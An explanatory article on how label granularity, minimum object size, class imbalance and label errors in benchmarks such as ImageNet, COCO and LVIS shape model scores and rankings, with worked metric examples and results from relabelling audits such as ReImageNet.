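# Label granularity, minimum object size and class imbalance in evaluation datasets for AI systems

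## What a test set decides before any model is scored

An evaluation dataset, or test set, is a fixed collection of items with reference answers and a scoring rule. Researchers use it to measure an AI system and keep it out of that system's training. The items may be photographs, exam questions, or office tasks for a software agent. Before any model is scored, the set's builders must decide how specific the labels are (label granularity), how small an item can be and still count (minimum object size), and how many items of each kind to include. If those numbers are very unequal, the set has a class imbalance. All three decisions can raise or lower a model's score, and sometimes change which model ranks first, even though the models themselves haven't changed.

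*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) defines a benchmark as having four parts: the thing to predict, a dataset with separate portions for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The model has to name the digit, from 0 to 9, and its score is the share it gets right. Decisions about label granularity, minimum object size and class imbalance hardly matter on MNIST, because the digits don't divide into finer classes, each image holds one digit of about the same size, and the ten digits appear in roughly equal numbers. These decisions matter more for photographs of kitchens and streets, and for conversations with a chatbot.

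Much of what researchers know about these decisions comes from three image collections. ImageNet holds more than 14 million photographs, sorted under about 21,800 entries of WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe a yearly challenge that used 1,000 of those entries as classes, with 50 validation photographs per class and one reference label per photograph. Its organisers had retired the classification track by 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). For COCO (Common Objects in Context), Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, gathered 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes, in which online workers outlined 2.5 million objects of 91 types. The benchmark scores detectors on 80 of those types. A detector has to find every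 instance, whereas an ImageNet classifier only has to name what a picture shows. Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019), in *LVIS*, set out to label more than 1,000 types of object in COCO's photographs; version 1 has 1,203, according to *A Benchmark of Long-tailed Instance Segmentation with Noisy Labels* (2022). LVIS is a federated dataset, which means that annotators label each class exhaustively only on its own subset of the photographs, and a detector's score for the class comes from that subset alone.

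### From a score to a claim

The designers of a test set choose its scoring rule as well as its labels. An ImageNet photograph may show a strawberry and an apple but carry only the label "strawberry". A model can't determine from the image which object the annotators labelled, so the organisers let each model name five objects and counted the answer right if any of them matched. Tests of language models are often stricter. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that the most common rule was exact matching, which gives credit only if the answer matches the reference.

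GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, uses that rule. Bean and colleagues divide it into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (short free answers to the word problems) and a metric (exact match). A model with a high score has solved a lot of grade-school word problems. That it can also reason is a separate claim. Validity is the degree to which the score supports the claim someone bases on it.

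On this account validity belongs to a use of the score, so the same number can support one claim well and another badly. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the relation as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measurements on a set of models F, A for the assumptions someone adds, and I for the inference they want to draw. The most modest inference is that a model will do about as well on new items of the same kind. Three assumptions are enough for it: the items are independent of the models (nobody trained on them), they are random draws from one population, and there are enough of them. To get from a score on ImageNet to skill at other image-classification problems, or at image classification in general, takes further assumptions and evidence for them.

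A test set with exactly 50 photographs for each of 1,000 classes breaks the assumption of random draws, because it is not a random sample of the photographs people take. The score on it estimates how well a model would do if ping-pong balls were photographed as often as sports cars. That estimate may be useful to someone who cares about breadth, but it is not an estimate of the share of a user's holiday pictures that the model would label correctly.

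Because of problems like these, Gupta and colleagues decided on the whole evaluation procedure before they collected any data. For medical and biological images, *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) similarly recommends writing down the properties of the problem, including the size of the structures and the balance of the classes, before picking a metric.

### The three choices in images and in text

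The same dog in a photograph could correctly be labelled "mammal", "dog" or "German shepherd", so whoever builds a test set must choose how specific its labels are. Lin and colleagues chose the words people ordinarily use for things, so COCO labels every dog "dog". The ImageNet challenge has included 120 separate dog breeds since 2012. Confusing a whippet with a greyhound therefore lowers a model's score on ImageNet but not on COCO. Reference answers for language models involve the same choice. If the reference answer to "When did Apollo 11 land on the Moon?" is "20 July 1969" and scoring requires an exact match, a model that replies "July 1969" gets no credit, though it would very likely have been right if the question had asked only for the year.

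PASCAL VOC, an older detection benchmark with 20 classes, is the clearest example of a minimum object size. Its organisers marked objects that covered very few pixels as "difficult" and ignored them in the scoring. Russakovsky and colleagues kept such objects in because some of their classes, such as nails and ping-pong balls, consist largely of very small instances. COCO reports results for small, medium and large objects separately as well as together. For text, which has no pixels, size could mean the time a task takes a skilled person. A test for software agents that includes only tasks of fifteen minutes or more also sets a minimum size, so its scores won't reflect failures on shorter tasks.

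COCO's classes are imbalanced. By Gupta and colleagues' figure, people make up 30% of the dataset, and the other 79 classes share the rest. On an exam for language models with 900 law questions and 100 astronomy questions, a model could answer every law question correctly and every astronomy question incorrectly and still score 90%.

The language-model cases here are invented, and the analogy between them and the image benchmarks does not come from any of the works named above. Whether the resemblance goes deeper is an empirical question.

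### The basic measures

Suppose 20 out of 100 photographs show a dog, and a model flags 25 as showing one and is right about 15 of them. It has missed 5 dogs, raised 10 false alarms and correctly left the other 70 photographs unflagged. The usual measures are different fractions calculated from these four counts.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all items that the model labels correctly | (15 + 70) / 100 = 85% |
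| Precision | share of the flagged items that are truly positive | 15 / 25 = 60% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | share of the positive items that the model flags | 15 / 20 = 75% |
| Specificity | share of the negative items that the model passes | 70 / 80 = 87.5% |

*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) points out that recall and sensitivity are two names for the same formula. The same table describes a judge, meaning a model or person that labels a system's outputs, if we replace the photographs with chatbot replies and the dogs with breaches of a safety rule.

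A model that never flagged anything would reach 80% accuracy on these photographs, with a recall of zero. This is one reason some evaluators prefer balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity. Precision also has a weakness, since it drops as positive items become rarer even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

When a test set has several classes, somebody has to decide how to combine their scores, and there is more than one correct way to do it. For example, a model might correctly name 81 of 90 dog photographs and 3 of 10 otter photographs. The micro average counts every photograph equally and gives 84%. The macro average counts every class equally, so it averages 90% for dogs and 30% for otters to give 60%.

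Object detection benchmarks typically judge whether a predicted box is in the right place by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a 10-by-10-pixel object inside a predicted box of 20 by 20. The shared area is 100 pixels and the total area is 400, so the IoU is 0.25. The box fails the usual threshold of 0.5, although it is off by only about 5 pixels on each side, roughly the average error of a human annotator. The same 5-pixel margin around a large object would make almost no difference to the IoU.

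Object detection has no true negatives, because nobody can count the places in a photograph where a detector rightly drew no box. Accuracy and specificity therefore can't be calculated. Precision and recall can, but they depend on how confident a detector must be before its boxes count. Lowering this threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. Suppose there are two dogs to find and a detector proposes four boxes which, from most to least confident, are a hit, a false positive, a hit and a false positive. At the first hit, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5; at the second, precision is 0.67 and recall is 1. The AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.83. If the same boxes came in the order false positive, hit, false positive, hit, precision would be 0.5 at each hit and the AP would be 0.5.

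A detection benchmark usually computes AP for each class and then takes the mean over classes, which is a macro average. COCO also averages over several IoU thresholds. Metric names are not always reliable. Reinke and colleagues found that a well-known 2018 cell-segmentation challenge scored entries by a "mean average precision" that used the formula for IoU in place of precision.

### The score as a weighted sum

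Freiesleben and Zezulka define the error of a model on a benchmark as the mean of its errors on the single items. Accuracy is a mean over items too, and any such mean splits into groups. Let there be N items in all, let group g hold n_g of them, and let s_g be the model's score on that group. The overall score is then

S = Σ w_g · s_g

with w_g = n_g / N. A group may be a class, a size range, a school subject or anything else that sorts the items. Plain accuracy thus contains a set of weights that perhaps nobody chose on purpose, namely the shares of the groups in the collection. In a macro average over G classes every weight is 1/G. Class-averaged AP fits the formula as well, with the AP of one class as s_g. Precision over a pooled set does not fit so neatly, because its denominator counts the model's own flags, and two models on the same items would have different weights.

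A choice about the test set can change S by changing a weight, by setting a weight to zero because the test set lacks those items, or by changing s_g through errors in the reference labels. Two imaginary models illustrate all three effects. Model A scores 95% on common items and 40% on rare ones. Model B scores 90% and 70%.

| Weight of common / rare items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 95 / 5 | 92.3% | 89.0% |
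| 50 / 50 | 67.5% | 80.0% |
| 100 / 0 | 95.0% | 90.0% |

With weights of 95% for common items and 5% for rare ones, model A scores 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 40 = 92.3 and leads by about three points. With equal weights, B leads by more than twelve. A is 5 points better on common items and 30 points worse on rare ones, so the models tie when rare items carry one seventh of the weight, about 14%, and B leads above that. If B were better on both kinds of item, it would lead under any weights, so the ranking can reverse only when each model is better on one kind.

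In the bottom row of the table, the builders have left out the rare items, for instance because they are too small to annotate. A wins comfortably, and the 30-point difference on those items does not affect the result.

Label granularity can also change the weights. In an average over classes, dogs account for 1.25% of the score in COCO, where they are one of 80 classes, and 12% in the ImageNet challenge, where 120 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds. Fine labels are also harder for annotators to get right, so granularity affects s_g itself.

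Suppose 20 of 100 rare items have the wrong reference label. If B's 70 correct answers are spread evenly, 14 of them fall on mislabelled items and are marked wrong, so B's score on the group drops from 70% to 56%. A's score drops from 40% to 32% in the same way. With equal weights, B still leads by 73.0% to 63.5%, but the gap shrinks from 12.5 points to 9.5. The ranking reverses if A learned from data with the same mistakes and repeats the wrong label on all 20 items. Its 40 truly correct answers then all fall among the other 80 items, so it scores 60% on the group and leads B by 77.5% to 73.0%.

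## Fine-grained classes and label errors in image benchmarks

Wrong reference labels are common in real test sets. Researchers usually compare image classifiers on ImageNet's validation set, which contains 50,000 photographs with public labels from the 1,000-class challenge. By the most thorough count so far, about 12% of those labels are wrong. Many of the errors arise because ImageNet has separate classes for things that few people can tell apart, such as weasels and polecats.

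### Where the labels came from

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's photographs got their labels. The ImageNet team took a class from WordNet and entered its name into several search engines, in several languages and with the name of the parent category added. For whippets, one query was "whippet dog". Every picture returned had the proposed label "whippet" before anyone looked at it.

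Paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, then saw a grid of these pictures with a description of the class and a link to Wikipedia. They ticked every picture that contained a whippet and ignored whatever else was in it. If a convincing majority ticked a picture, it went into ImageNet. The workers never saw the other 999 classes, so they could not know which similar dogs had their own class. They could not have used the full list very well either, since it includes 24 breeds of terrier.

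Annotators tend to say yes when asked whether a picture contains a particular class, such as a whippet. To measure this effect, Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet validation images, ten per class, and asked new annotators whether each image contained each of about 14 candidate labels. The candidates were the original ImageNet label and the top five predictions of ten models. For nearly 40% of the images, annotators accepted another label at least as often as ImageNet's. They sometimes accepted as many as ten labels for a picture in which they saw only one object. When the researchers instead showed the plausible labels together and asked which one fitted the main object, annotators chose far fewer labels.

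The workers who checked ImageNet's labels caught few of the search engines' mistakes between similar classes. More workers would not have helped much, because people who don't know the difference between two animals tend to make the same mistake, and a majority vote preserves it. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, hired an expert to relabel four classes from the weasel family. The expert found that 68% of the "mink" labels were correct, 44% of the "weasel" labels, 32% of the "polecat" labels and 2% of the "black-footed ferret" labels (one photograph out of 50). Most of the supposed black-footed ferrets were domestic ferrets, which have no class in ImageNet.

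Even an expert can't label some classes consistently, because the classes overlap. For example, "laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes. WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the photographs in that class show sunglasses, as do those in the class "sunglasses". The "tiger cat" class contains striped house cats, South American wild cats and many tigers, although tabbies and tigers have separate classes. Kisel and colleagues list 151 classes with problems of this kind. OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text, scored 73.5% on those classes and 86.6% on the rest, a gap caused partly by the model and partly by the labels.

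Finally, many photographs show more than one object. Tsipras and colleagues found objects from at least two ImageNet classes in more than a fifth of the images they studied. In nearly a third of those, most annotators thought the main object was not the one the label named. For instance, a photograph labelled "pickelhaube" (a spiked helmet) may mostly show a military uniform, which is also an ImageNet class.

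### Audits from 2020 to 2024

Under the original labels, the models that Tsipras and colleagues tested were about 10 percentage points less accurate on images with several objects than on images with one. The difference almost vanished under multilabel accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if it matches any object in the image.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) extended the relabelling to the whole validation set. Beyer and colleagues kept the original label where six models all agreed with it, which was the case for about half the images. For the other 24,889, five crowd workers per image judged up to eight candidate labels at a time. The new labels, named ReaL, cover 46,837 images; the remaining 3,163 were left without a label and excluded. Progress looked slower on ReaL. An extra point of accuracy on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 points on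 ReaL among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. ReaL did little to improve the labels for the finest classes. The crowd workers often couldn't decide between similar animals, so Beyer and colleagues counted the original ImageNet label as a sixth vote on animal photographs.

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had five researchers, instead of crowd workers, review all 676 apparent mistakes by one large model on 20,000 validation images under multilabel scoring. In 298 cases (44%), the panel found that the model was right, the picture was unclear, or the reference label was faulty. Of the remaining 378 mistakes, 78% were confusions between similar classes.

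These audits often gave the same image different labels, and each team had its own idea of what a class included. Kisel and colleagues compared several audits and found that 57% of the validation images had been checked by more than one audit, but only 33% of all validation images got the same labels from every audit that checked them.

### ReImageNet

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images from scratch in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and named the result ReImageNet. An earlier relabelling, in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), covered only 625 of the classes.

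Seven people aged 16 to 50 labelled the images. They were not experts in the subjects, though the team included dog and car enthusiasts and people with a background in geology. Volkov and colleagues trained them on classes chosen for their difficulty and reviewed the results before they started the real task.

The annotators worked through the 1,000 classes in 97 groups of related classes, with a median of seven per group, so a person labelling a terrier had similar breeds in view, which the original workers did not. The groups started from shared parents in WordNet but needed a lot of manual correction. The birds could not be neatly subdivided, so they stayed in one group of 59 classes.

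Before labelling a group, annotators looked through its photographs, read about the classes and wrote a working definition of each in a shared table. These definitions matched the photographs more closely than they matched WordNet. For example, the class "ear, spike, capitulum" should mean a spike of grain, but most of its photographs show corn. When possible, the team renamed such classes and kept their images. ReImageNet's error rate is therefore the share of labels that are wrong under the revised definitions. The rate would presumably be higher under WordNet's definitions.

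For each photograph, the labelling software suggested up to five boxes from an object detector and listed OpenCLIP's 20 most likely classes, with example pictures. Annotators could accept, change or ignore these suggestions. For animals and plants, they also consulted iNaturalist, a site with expert-verified photographs of species. Sometimes they needed more evidence, as with a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper". A reverse image search traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which confirmed that the snake was a sidewinder. The two species look almost identical to a non-expert.

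Volkov and colleagues had expected to settle the guidelines in advance, but annotators kept asking about cases the guidelines didn't cover, such as whether a toy gun is a gun or a face in a mirror counts as a face. More such cases emerged when several annotators unknowingly labelled the same images and gave different answers. The team revised class definitions and added tags for toys and drawings, for reflections, and for objects identifiable only by reading text. They also gave up trying to label every visible object, however tiny.

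Because the rules changed during the first round, annotators are now checking all the images again, this time with suggestions from multimodal language models. In an earlier trial on difficult images where one such model, GPT-4o, disagreed with the annotators, they adopted its answer or added it to their own in about half the cases. Volkov and colleagues expect the second round to produce only minor changes.

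| Result of the relabelling | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid label, and the original label matches it | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several valid labels, including the original | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One valid label, but the original is wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid labels, but the original is not among them | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No object from any ImageNet class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The last three rows add up to 12%, the share of original labels that were wrong. Images with several valid labels make up 33.3% of the set, more than the 14.9% in ReaL or the 21.6% that Tsipras and colleagues found. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to their early attempt to label everything, so this figure partly reflects how thoroughly the annotators searched.

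ReImageNet also has weaknesses. All seven annotators have a European background, and some classes, such as the abaya (a robe worn by women in parts of the Muslim world), were unfamiliar to them. They could still get species wrong. A mistake about a class in the shared table would affect every image of that class, and the on-screen suggestions may have influenced the annotators' choices.

### Separating fine classes from the one-label rule

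In the 30.6% of images with several valid labels including the original, the original label was correct but incomplete, because each image was allowed only one label. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image labelled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence. Merging the finer classes would not help, because the ox, the barn and the fence would still belong to different classes.

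Another 8.3% of the images show something from an ImageNet class, but the original label is wrong. Adding more labels doesn't fix these unless the right one is among them. Fine-grained classes don't explain all of these errors, since some are plain mistakes, such as "pier" for a picture of a suspension bridge. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) likewise separates labels that match nothing in the picture from labels for a similar class and labels that are too broad or too narrow.

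Peychev and colleagues estimated how much each problem contributes to model errors. They wrote a program that sorted the mistakes of 962 classifiers. It first removed mistakes that overlapping classes or missing labels could explain, then checked whether the model had confused two classes from the same group of look-alikes in each remaining mistake. The researchers had drawn up 161 such groups by hand, based on which classes an untrained person could reasonably mix up.

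Missing labels, which result from giving each image only one label, explained up to 60% of model errors under the original labels, and they mattered more for man-made objects than for living things. Among the errors that remained under multilabel scoring, confusions between similar fine-grained classes accounted for up to 88% for living things and up to 50% for man-made objects. These shares are probably too high, because the program assigned each error the mildest explanation that fitted. They describe only model errors, but Tsipras and colleagues found that annotators confused similar classes, such as dog breeds, even more than models did.

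The two problems are partly linked, because fine-grained classes can also give an image extra valid labels. ImageNet has separate classes for computer keyboards and space bars, so both labels are correct for almost every picture of a keyboard.

### What the new labels do to scores

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on the 48,114 images that have at least one valid label. When scoring against the new labels, they accepted any valid label for an image and treated near-synonyms such as "laptop" and "notebook" as equal.

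| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |
| Gemma 4 | multimodal language model | 69.48% | 74.87% | +5.39 |
| SigLIP | image-text matching | 84.87% | 87.86% | +2.99 |
| SigLIP2 | image-text matching | 85.82% | 88.43% | +2.61 |
| SigLIP2-g | image-text matching | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
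| DINOv3 | supervised | 86.49% | 87.69% | +1.20 |
| EfficientNetV2 | supervised | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | supervised | 89.82% | 90.52% | +0.70 |
| EVA-02 | supervised | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |

The ranking changes a little. EVA-02 stays first, but EfficientNetV2 drops from third to fifth, behind two versions of SigLIP2. The gap between types of model changes more. GPT-5.4 was almost 19 points behind EVA-02 with the old labels and is about 14 behind with the new ones.

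The unequal gains most likely come from differences in training. Supervised classifiers learn from ImageNet's training photographs, whose labels come from the same search engines and the same kind of check as the old evaluation labels. They can therefore learn the typical labeling mistakes as well as what things look like. A multimodal language model relies much less on those training labels, so it may be marked wrong for correctly naming the sidewinder that was labeled a Saharan horned viper. Volkov and colleagues conclude that models which depend less on supervised training are more sensitive to label quality.

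Beyer and colleagues had already shown that classifiers pick up labelling habits. Most photographs labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the ImageNet label about 30% of the time, but two strong classifiers did so 71% of the time. They had apparently learned which of several visible objects the label was likely to name.

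A rough calculation from the ReImageNet results suggests that EVA-02 repeats the wrong original label on at least about a third of the 4,150 images that have a valid class but were mislabelled. It gives a valid answer on about 1,396 of these images, and each of those answers counts as correct only under the new labels. It can't lose credit on the other images, because their original labels are still accepted. Its total rises by only about 24 images, so it must have lost credit on at least 1,370 or so images where it had matched a wrong label. The true number is higher if it also gained credit on images with several valid labels. Some of these matches would be ordinary confusions, since a model can mistake a sidewinder for a horned viper without having learned the error from mislabelled data. The same calculation gives no minimum for GPT-5.4.

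The annotators' tools may also have contributed. Suggestions from OpenCLIP and multimodal language models may have swayed the annotators and biased the new labels towards the answers of similar models. The size of this effect is unknown.

### Is multilabel scoring just more lenient?

Part of the rise is automatic, because more answers count as correct. Volkov and colleagues say that the new scores are not directly comparable with older single-label results. By their figures, GPT-5.4 gives a valid answer on about 1,830 of the images whose original label was wrong, which accounts for at most 3.8 points of its 5.1-point gain. At least 1.3 points must therefore come from images where the original label was correct and the model named something else that was equally valid.

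Whether those 1.3 points are undeserved depends on what the test is for. If it is meant to measure object recognition, there is little reason to mark "barn" wrong for the picture of the ox. Multilabel scoring is also stricter than the challenge's original rule, which allowed five guesses per image. Tsipras and colleagues point out that this rule inflates scores even on pictures of a single object, because the model can make several wrong guesses without penalty.

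Accuracy hardly rises with the number of labels per image. GPT-5.4 scores 77.9% on images with one label, 76.7% with two and 79.0% with six or more. This suggests that extra labels don't make the test much easier, but it is fairly weak evidence, because images with many labels tend to show cluttered scenes, and the clutter could cancel out any advantage from the extra labels.

Volkov and colleagues also ran a test that allows only one answer. They cut out the largest rectangle around each labelled object that didn't touch another labelled object, and left out objects whose boxes overlapped. This gave 38,628 crops, each of which had exactly one labelled object and covered 82% of the original image on average. Every model they tested did worse on the crops than on whole images. EVA-02 fell from 91.4% to 77.8%, SigLIP2-g from 89.0% to 78.9% and Gemma 4 from 75.4% to 65.8%. EVA-02 lost its lead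 to SigLIP2-g, and its advantage over Gemma 4 shrank from 16 points to 12.

So the smaller gap between supervised and multimodal models doesn't depend on accepting several answers. The cropping may still explain part of it, because supervised models train on whole photographs. When Volkov and colleagues cropped tightly around every object, EVA-02 lost 33.5 points and Gemma 4 only 15.7, which suggests that unfamiliar framing hurts supervised models more.

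Another strict test used 323 whole images with several labels. In each image, all the objects that viewers immediately notice belong to the same class, and only that class counted as correct. Gemma 4 scored 82.0%, GPT-5.4 79.6%, EVA-02 74.3% and Qwen3-VL 67.8%. The result is largely inconclusive because there were so few images and the multimodal models scored both above and below EVA-02.

The review by Vasudevan and colleagues suggests that multilabel scoring does not excuse real failures. After they had accepted every defensible answer, 378 mistakes remained, and they judged that a person who knew the classes would find about 41% of these obviously wrong. In one, the model called a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

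### Errors in test sets built from ImageNet

Researchers have built many test sets on ImageNet. Some reuse its photographs and labels, including the wrong labels. Others have new photographs and labels but keep the same classes, some of which have overlapping definitions or cover species that look alike.

Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in six datasets derived from ImageNet using GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, two models that tend to make different mistakes. They looked only at images on which both models gave the same answer. On ImageNet, checked against the new labels, this shared answer was wrong between 2% and 5% of the time, depending on which classes they included. On the derived sets, it disagreed with the label 1.7 to 5.8 times as often, and they attribute the excess to wrong labels. ImageNet-Sketch contains about 51,000 drawings, and the models agreed on 33,120 of them.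 The shared answer disagreed with the label for 13.4% of those drawings, against an expected 4.7%, and the difference amounts to about 2,860 wrong labels.

Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, but that holds only if the two models are as reliable on the new images as on ImageNet. This is doubtful for sketches and even more doubtful for ImageNet-A, which has the highest ratio. Its makers chose photographs that an earlier classifier had misclassified, so the two models could easily give the same wrong answer.

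ImageNet-Hard was built from images that none of the models tested could classify correctly, under any crop tried. Models also fail when the label is wrong, so this selection method collects label errors along with difficult images. About half of the benchmark's 10,980 images come from ImageNet, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) looked these up in ReImageNet to count the label errors. Of the 5,464 that ReImageNet's annotators had decided on, 32% had no correct label. A model that recognised every object perfectly would still be marked wrong on about a third of those 5,464 images.

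## Answers that are right at another level of detail

A multimodal language model can answer "dog", but an ImageNet classifier can't, because ImageNet has classes for dog breeds but none for dogs in general. If a photograph is labelled "Norfolk terrier", the answer "dog" is true but less specific than the label, and exact matching gives it no credit. Exact matching also gives no credit if the label is "dog" and the model answers "Norfolk terrier", even though that answer is more specific and implies the label.

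### Classes that apply to the same object

Gupta and colleagues had to deal with this problem when they designed LVIS. PASCAL VOC and COCO avoid it by using classes that exclude one another, such as "car" and "potted plant". LVIS has more than 1,000 classes, so some inevitably apply to the same object. Two classes may partially overlap, as "toy" and "deer" do, since a toy deer belongs to both. One class may be the parent of another, as "vehicle" is of "car". Or two classes may be synonyms, like "backpack" and "rucksack".

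Scoring is unfair when an object has only some of its correct labels. If annotators label a toy deer only as "toy", a detector that outputs "deer" is right, but its output counts as a false positive.

LVIS handles synonyms easily by treating each group of synonyms in WordNet as one class. For pairs of classes that overlap or are parent and child, annotators could check every object against every class, but with 164,000 photographs that would take an enormous amount of work and force yes-or-no decisions on many ambiguous cases.

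Gupta and colleagues instead gave each class two separate sets of photographs: a positive set, in which annotators outline every instance of the class, and a negative set, in which they confirm that there are none. Only photographs in these two sets count towards the AP for the class. If the photograph of the toy deer is in the positive set for "toy" but in neither set for "deer", the output "deer" has no effect on the detector's score. If the photograph is also in the positive set for "deer", annotators should have outlined the toy as a deer too, and the detection counts as correct. The organisers don't disclose which test photographs belong to which sets, so a detector has to look for every class in every photograph.

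In about 9% of cases, some instances of the class in a positive photograph have no outline, often because the photograph shows a crowd of similar objects. The scoring then ignores false positives for that class but still checks whether the detector finds the outlined instances.

The evaluation treats parent and child classes like any other classes, so a detector should label a canoe both "canoe" and "boat" to do well. The federated design protects a detector that gives extra correct labels, but one that outputs only "canoe" misses a boat whenever the photograph is in the positive set for "boat".

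### Merging classes can reverse a ranking

A classifier that gives one answer per photograph can't answer at two levels of detail at once. Test set builders can still make the labels coarser by merging classes, for example by replacing every breed label with "dog".

Suppose two models each label 100 photographs of dogs. Model A names the right breed in 60 and at least recognises a dog in 95. Model B names the right breed in 55 and at least recognises a dog in 99. A leads by 60% to 55% with breed labels, but if those labels are merged into a single "dog" label, the same answers put B ahead by 99% to 95%. Merging can't lower a score, because every answer that matched its label still matches. Here it raises A's score by 35 points and B's by 44. An app for identifying breeds would do better with A, and a camera that opens a dog flap would do better with B.

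The merged test also needs photographs of other things. On these 100 photographs alone, a program that always answered "dog" would score 100%.

Partial credit is a compromise between the two label sets. If an answer that is right only in saying the animal is a dog earns a fraction λ of a point, A scores 60 + 35λ and B scores 55 + 44λ. A ranks first when λ is below 5/9 (about 0.56), B ranks first when it is above, and they tie at 5/9.

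A single λ also treats a true but vague answer, such as "dog" for a whippet, the same as a false one, such as "greyhound". Some scores based on a class tree distinguish between them.

### Credit by distance in a class tree

One measure of a mistake's severity is the height of the lowest common ancestor, the most specific class that contains both the answer and the label. Height is the number of steps from that class down to the lowest level beneath it. If a tree runs from "thing" through "animal", "dog" and "terrier" to "Norfolk terrier", then confusing a Norfolk terrier with a Border terrier has severity 1, because both are terriers. Confusing it with a beagle has severity 2.

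Researchers often average severity over the mistakes alone, which can make a worse model look better. Suppose a model makes ten mistakes on 100 photographs, five of severity 1 and five of severity 3, for an average of 2. If it makes ten more of severity 1, the average drops to 1.5. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found that existing methods for reducing severity lowered the average largely by adding mild mistakes. Averaging over all photographs, with correct answers counted as zero, corrects this. In the example, that average rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

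Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, used two older measures that separate vague answers from false ones. Let anc(v) be the set containing class v and everything above it in the tree. For an answer p and a label g,

hierarchical precision = |anc(p) ∩ anc(g)| / |anc(p)|

hierarchical recall = |anc(p) ∩ anc(g)| / |anc(g)|

Precision is the share of the answer's path that is correct, and recall is the share of the label's path that the answer covers. A test averages both over all photographs. The table shows both for a photograph labelled "Norfolk terrier", using the tree above with "beagle" placed under "hound", "cat" directly under "animal" and "bicycle" directly under "thing".

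| Answer | Severity | Hierarchical precision | Hierarchical recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Border terrier | 1 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| beagle | 2 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| cat | 3 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| bicycle | 4 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/5 = 0.20 |

"Dog" and "beagle" have the same severity and recall, so only precision distinguishes the true answer, "dog", from the false one. But precision is also higher for vaguer wrong answers, and "cat" scores above "beagle" because its path is shorter. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues combine precision and recall by taking their harmonic mean, which is 0.80 for the false answer "Border terrier" and 0.75 for the true answer "dog". That ranking may suit someone sorting holiday pictures, but not someone who will act on the breed name.

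All of these scores assume that every step in the tree matters equally. Inserting "mammal" between "animal" and "dog" would raise recall for the answer "dog" from 0.60 to 0.67, even though the answer is the same. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues note that even trees curated by experts are more finely divided in some places than in others, and suggest that experts could weight the steps. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) concludes that what counts as a better mistake depends crucially on the relationships chosen between classes.

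The distance between two classes in a label tree may also have little to do with how alike they look. In *Measuring Dataset Granularity*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2019) compared photographs using features from a neural network. They found ten classes in a dataset of bird species that were easier to tell apart than the ten classes of CIFAR-10, an image dataset that researchers usually regard as coarse.

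These details can change the ranking of models A and B. If all their vague answers were "dog", each would earn a recall of 0.60, and B would lead by 81.4 to 81.0. If the models had answered "cat" for the remaining photographs, those answers would earn 0.40 each, and A would lead by 83.0 to 81.8.

### Scoring free-text answers

A language model's answer also has to be matched to a class in the tree before its distance can be calculated. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues matched 416 answers by hand and compared several automatic methods with those matches. The best method chose the exact class for 47% of answers. Its errors were often close to the right class, with a combined score of 0.80.

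They then used this method to rank eight models on 6,000 photographs, drawn at random from a collection that covers 10,000 species. The models are older, but their order changed a lot with the scoring rule. LLaVA came last under exact matching but had high hierarchical precision, because its answers were often vague but rarely off the correct path. GPT-4 came first on every measure except hierarchical precision and the combined score, where Qwen-VL-Chat led. GPT-4's answers were more specific than Qwen-VL-Chat's, but more of the added detail was wrong. Small differences between models mean little here because of the errors in the matching.

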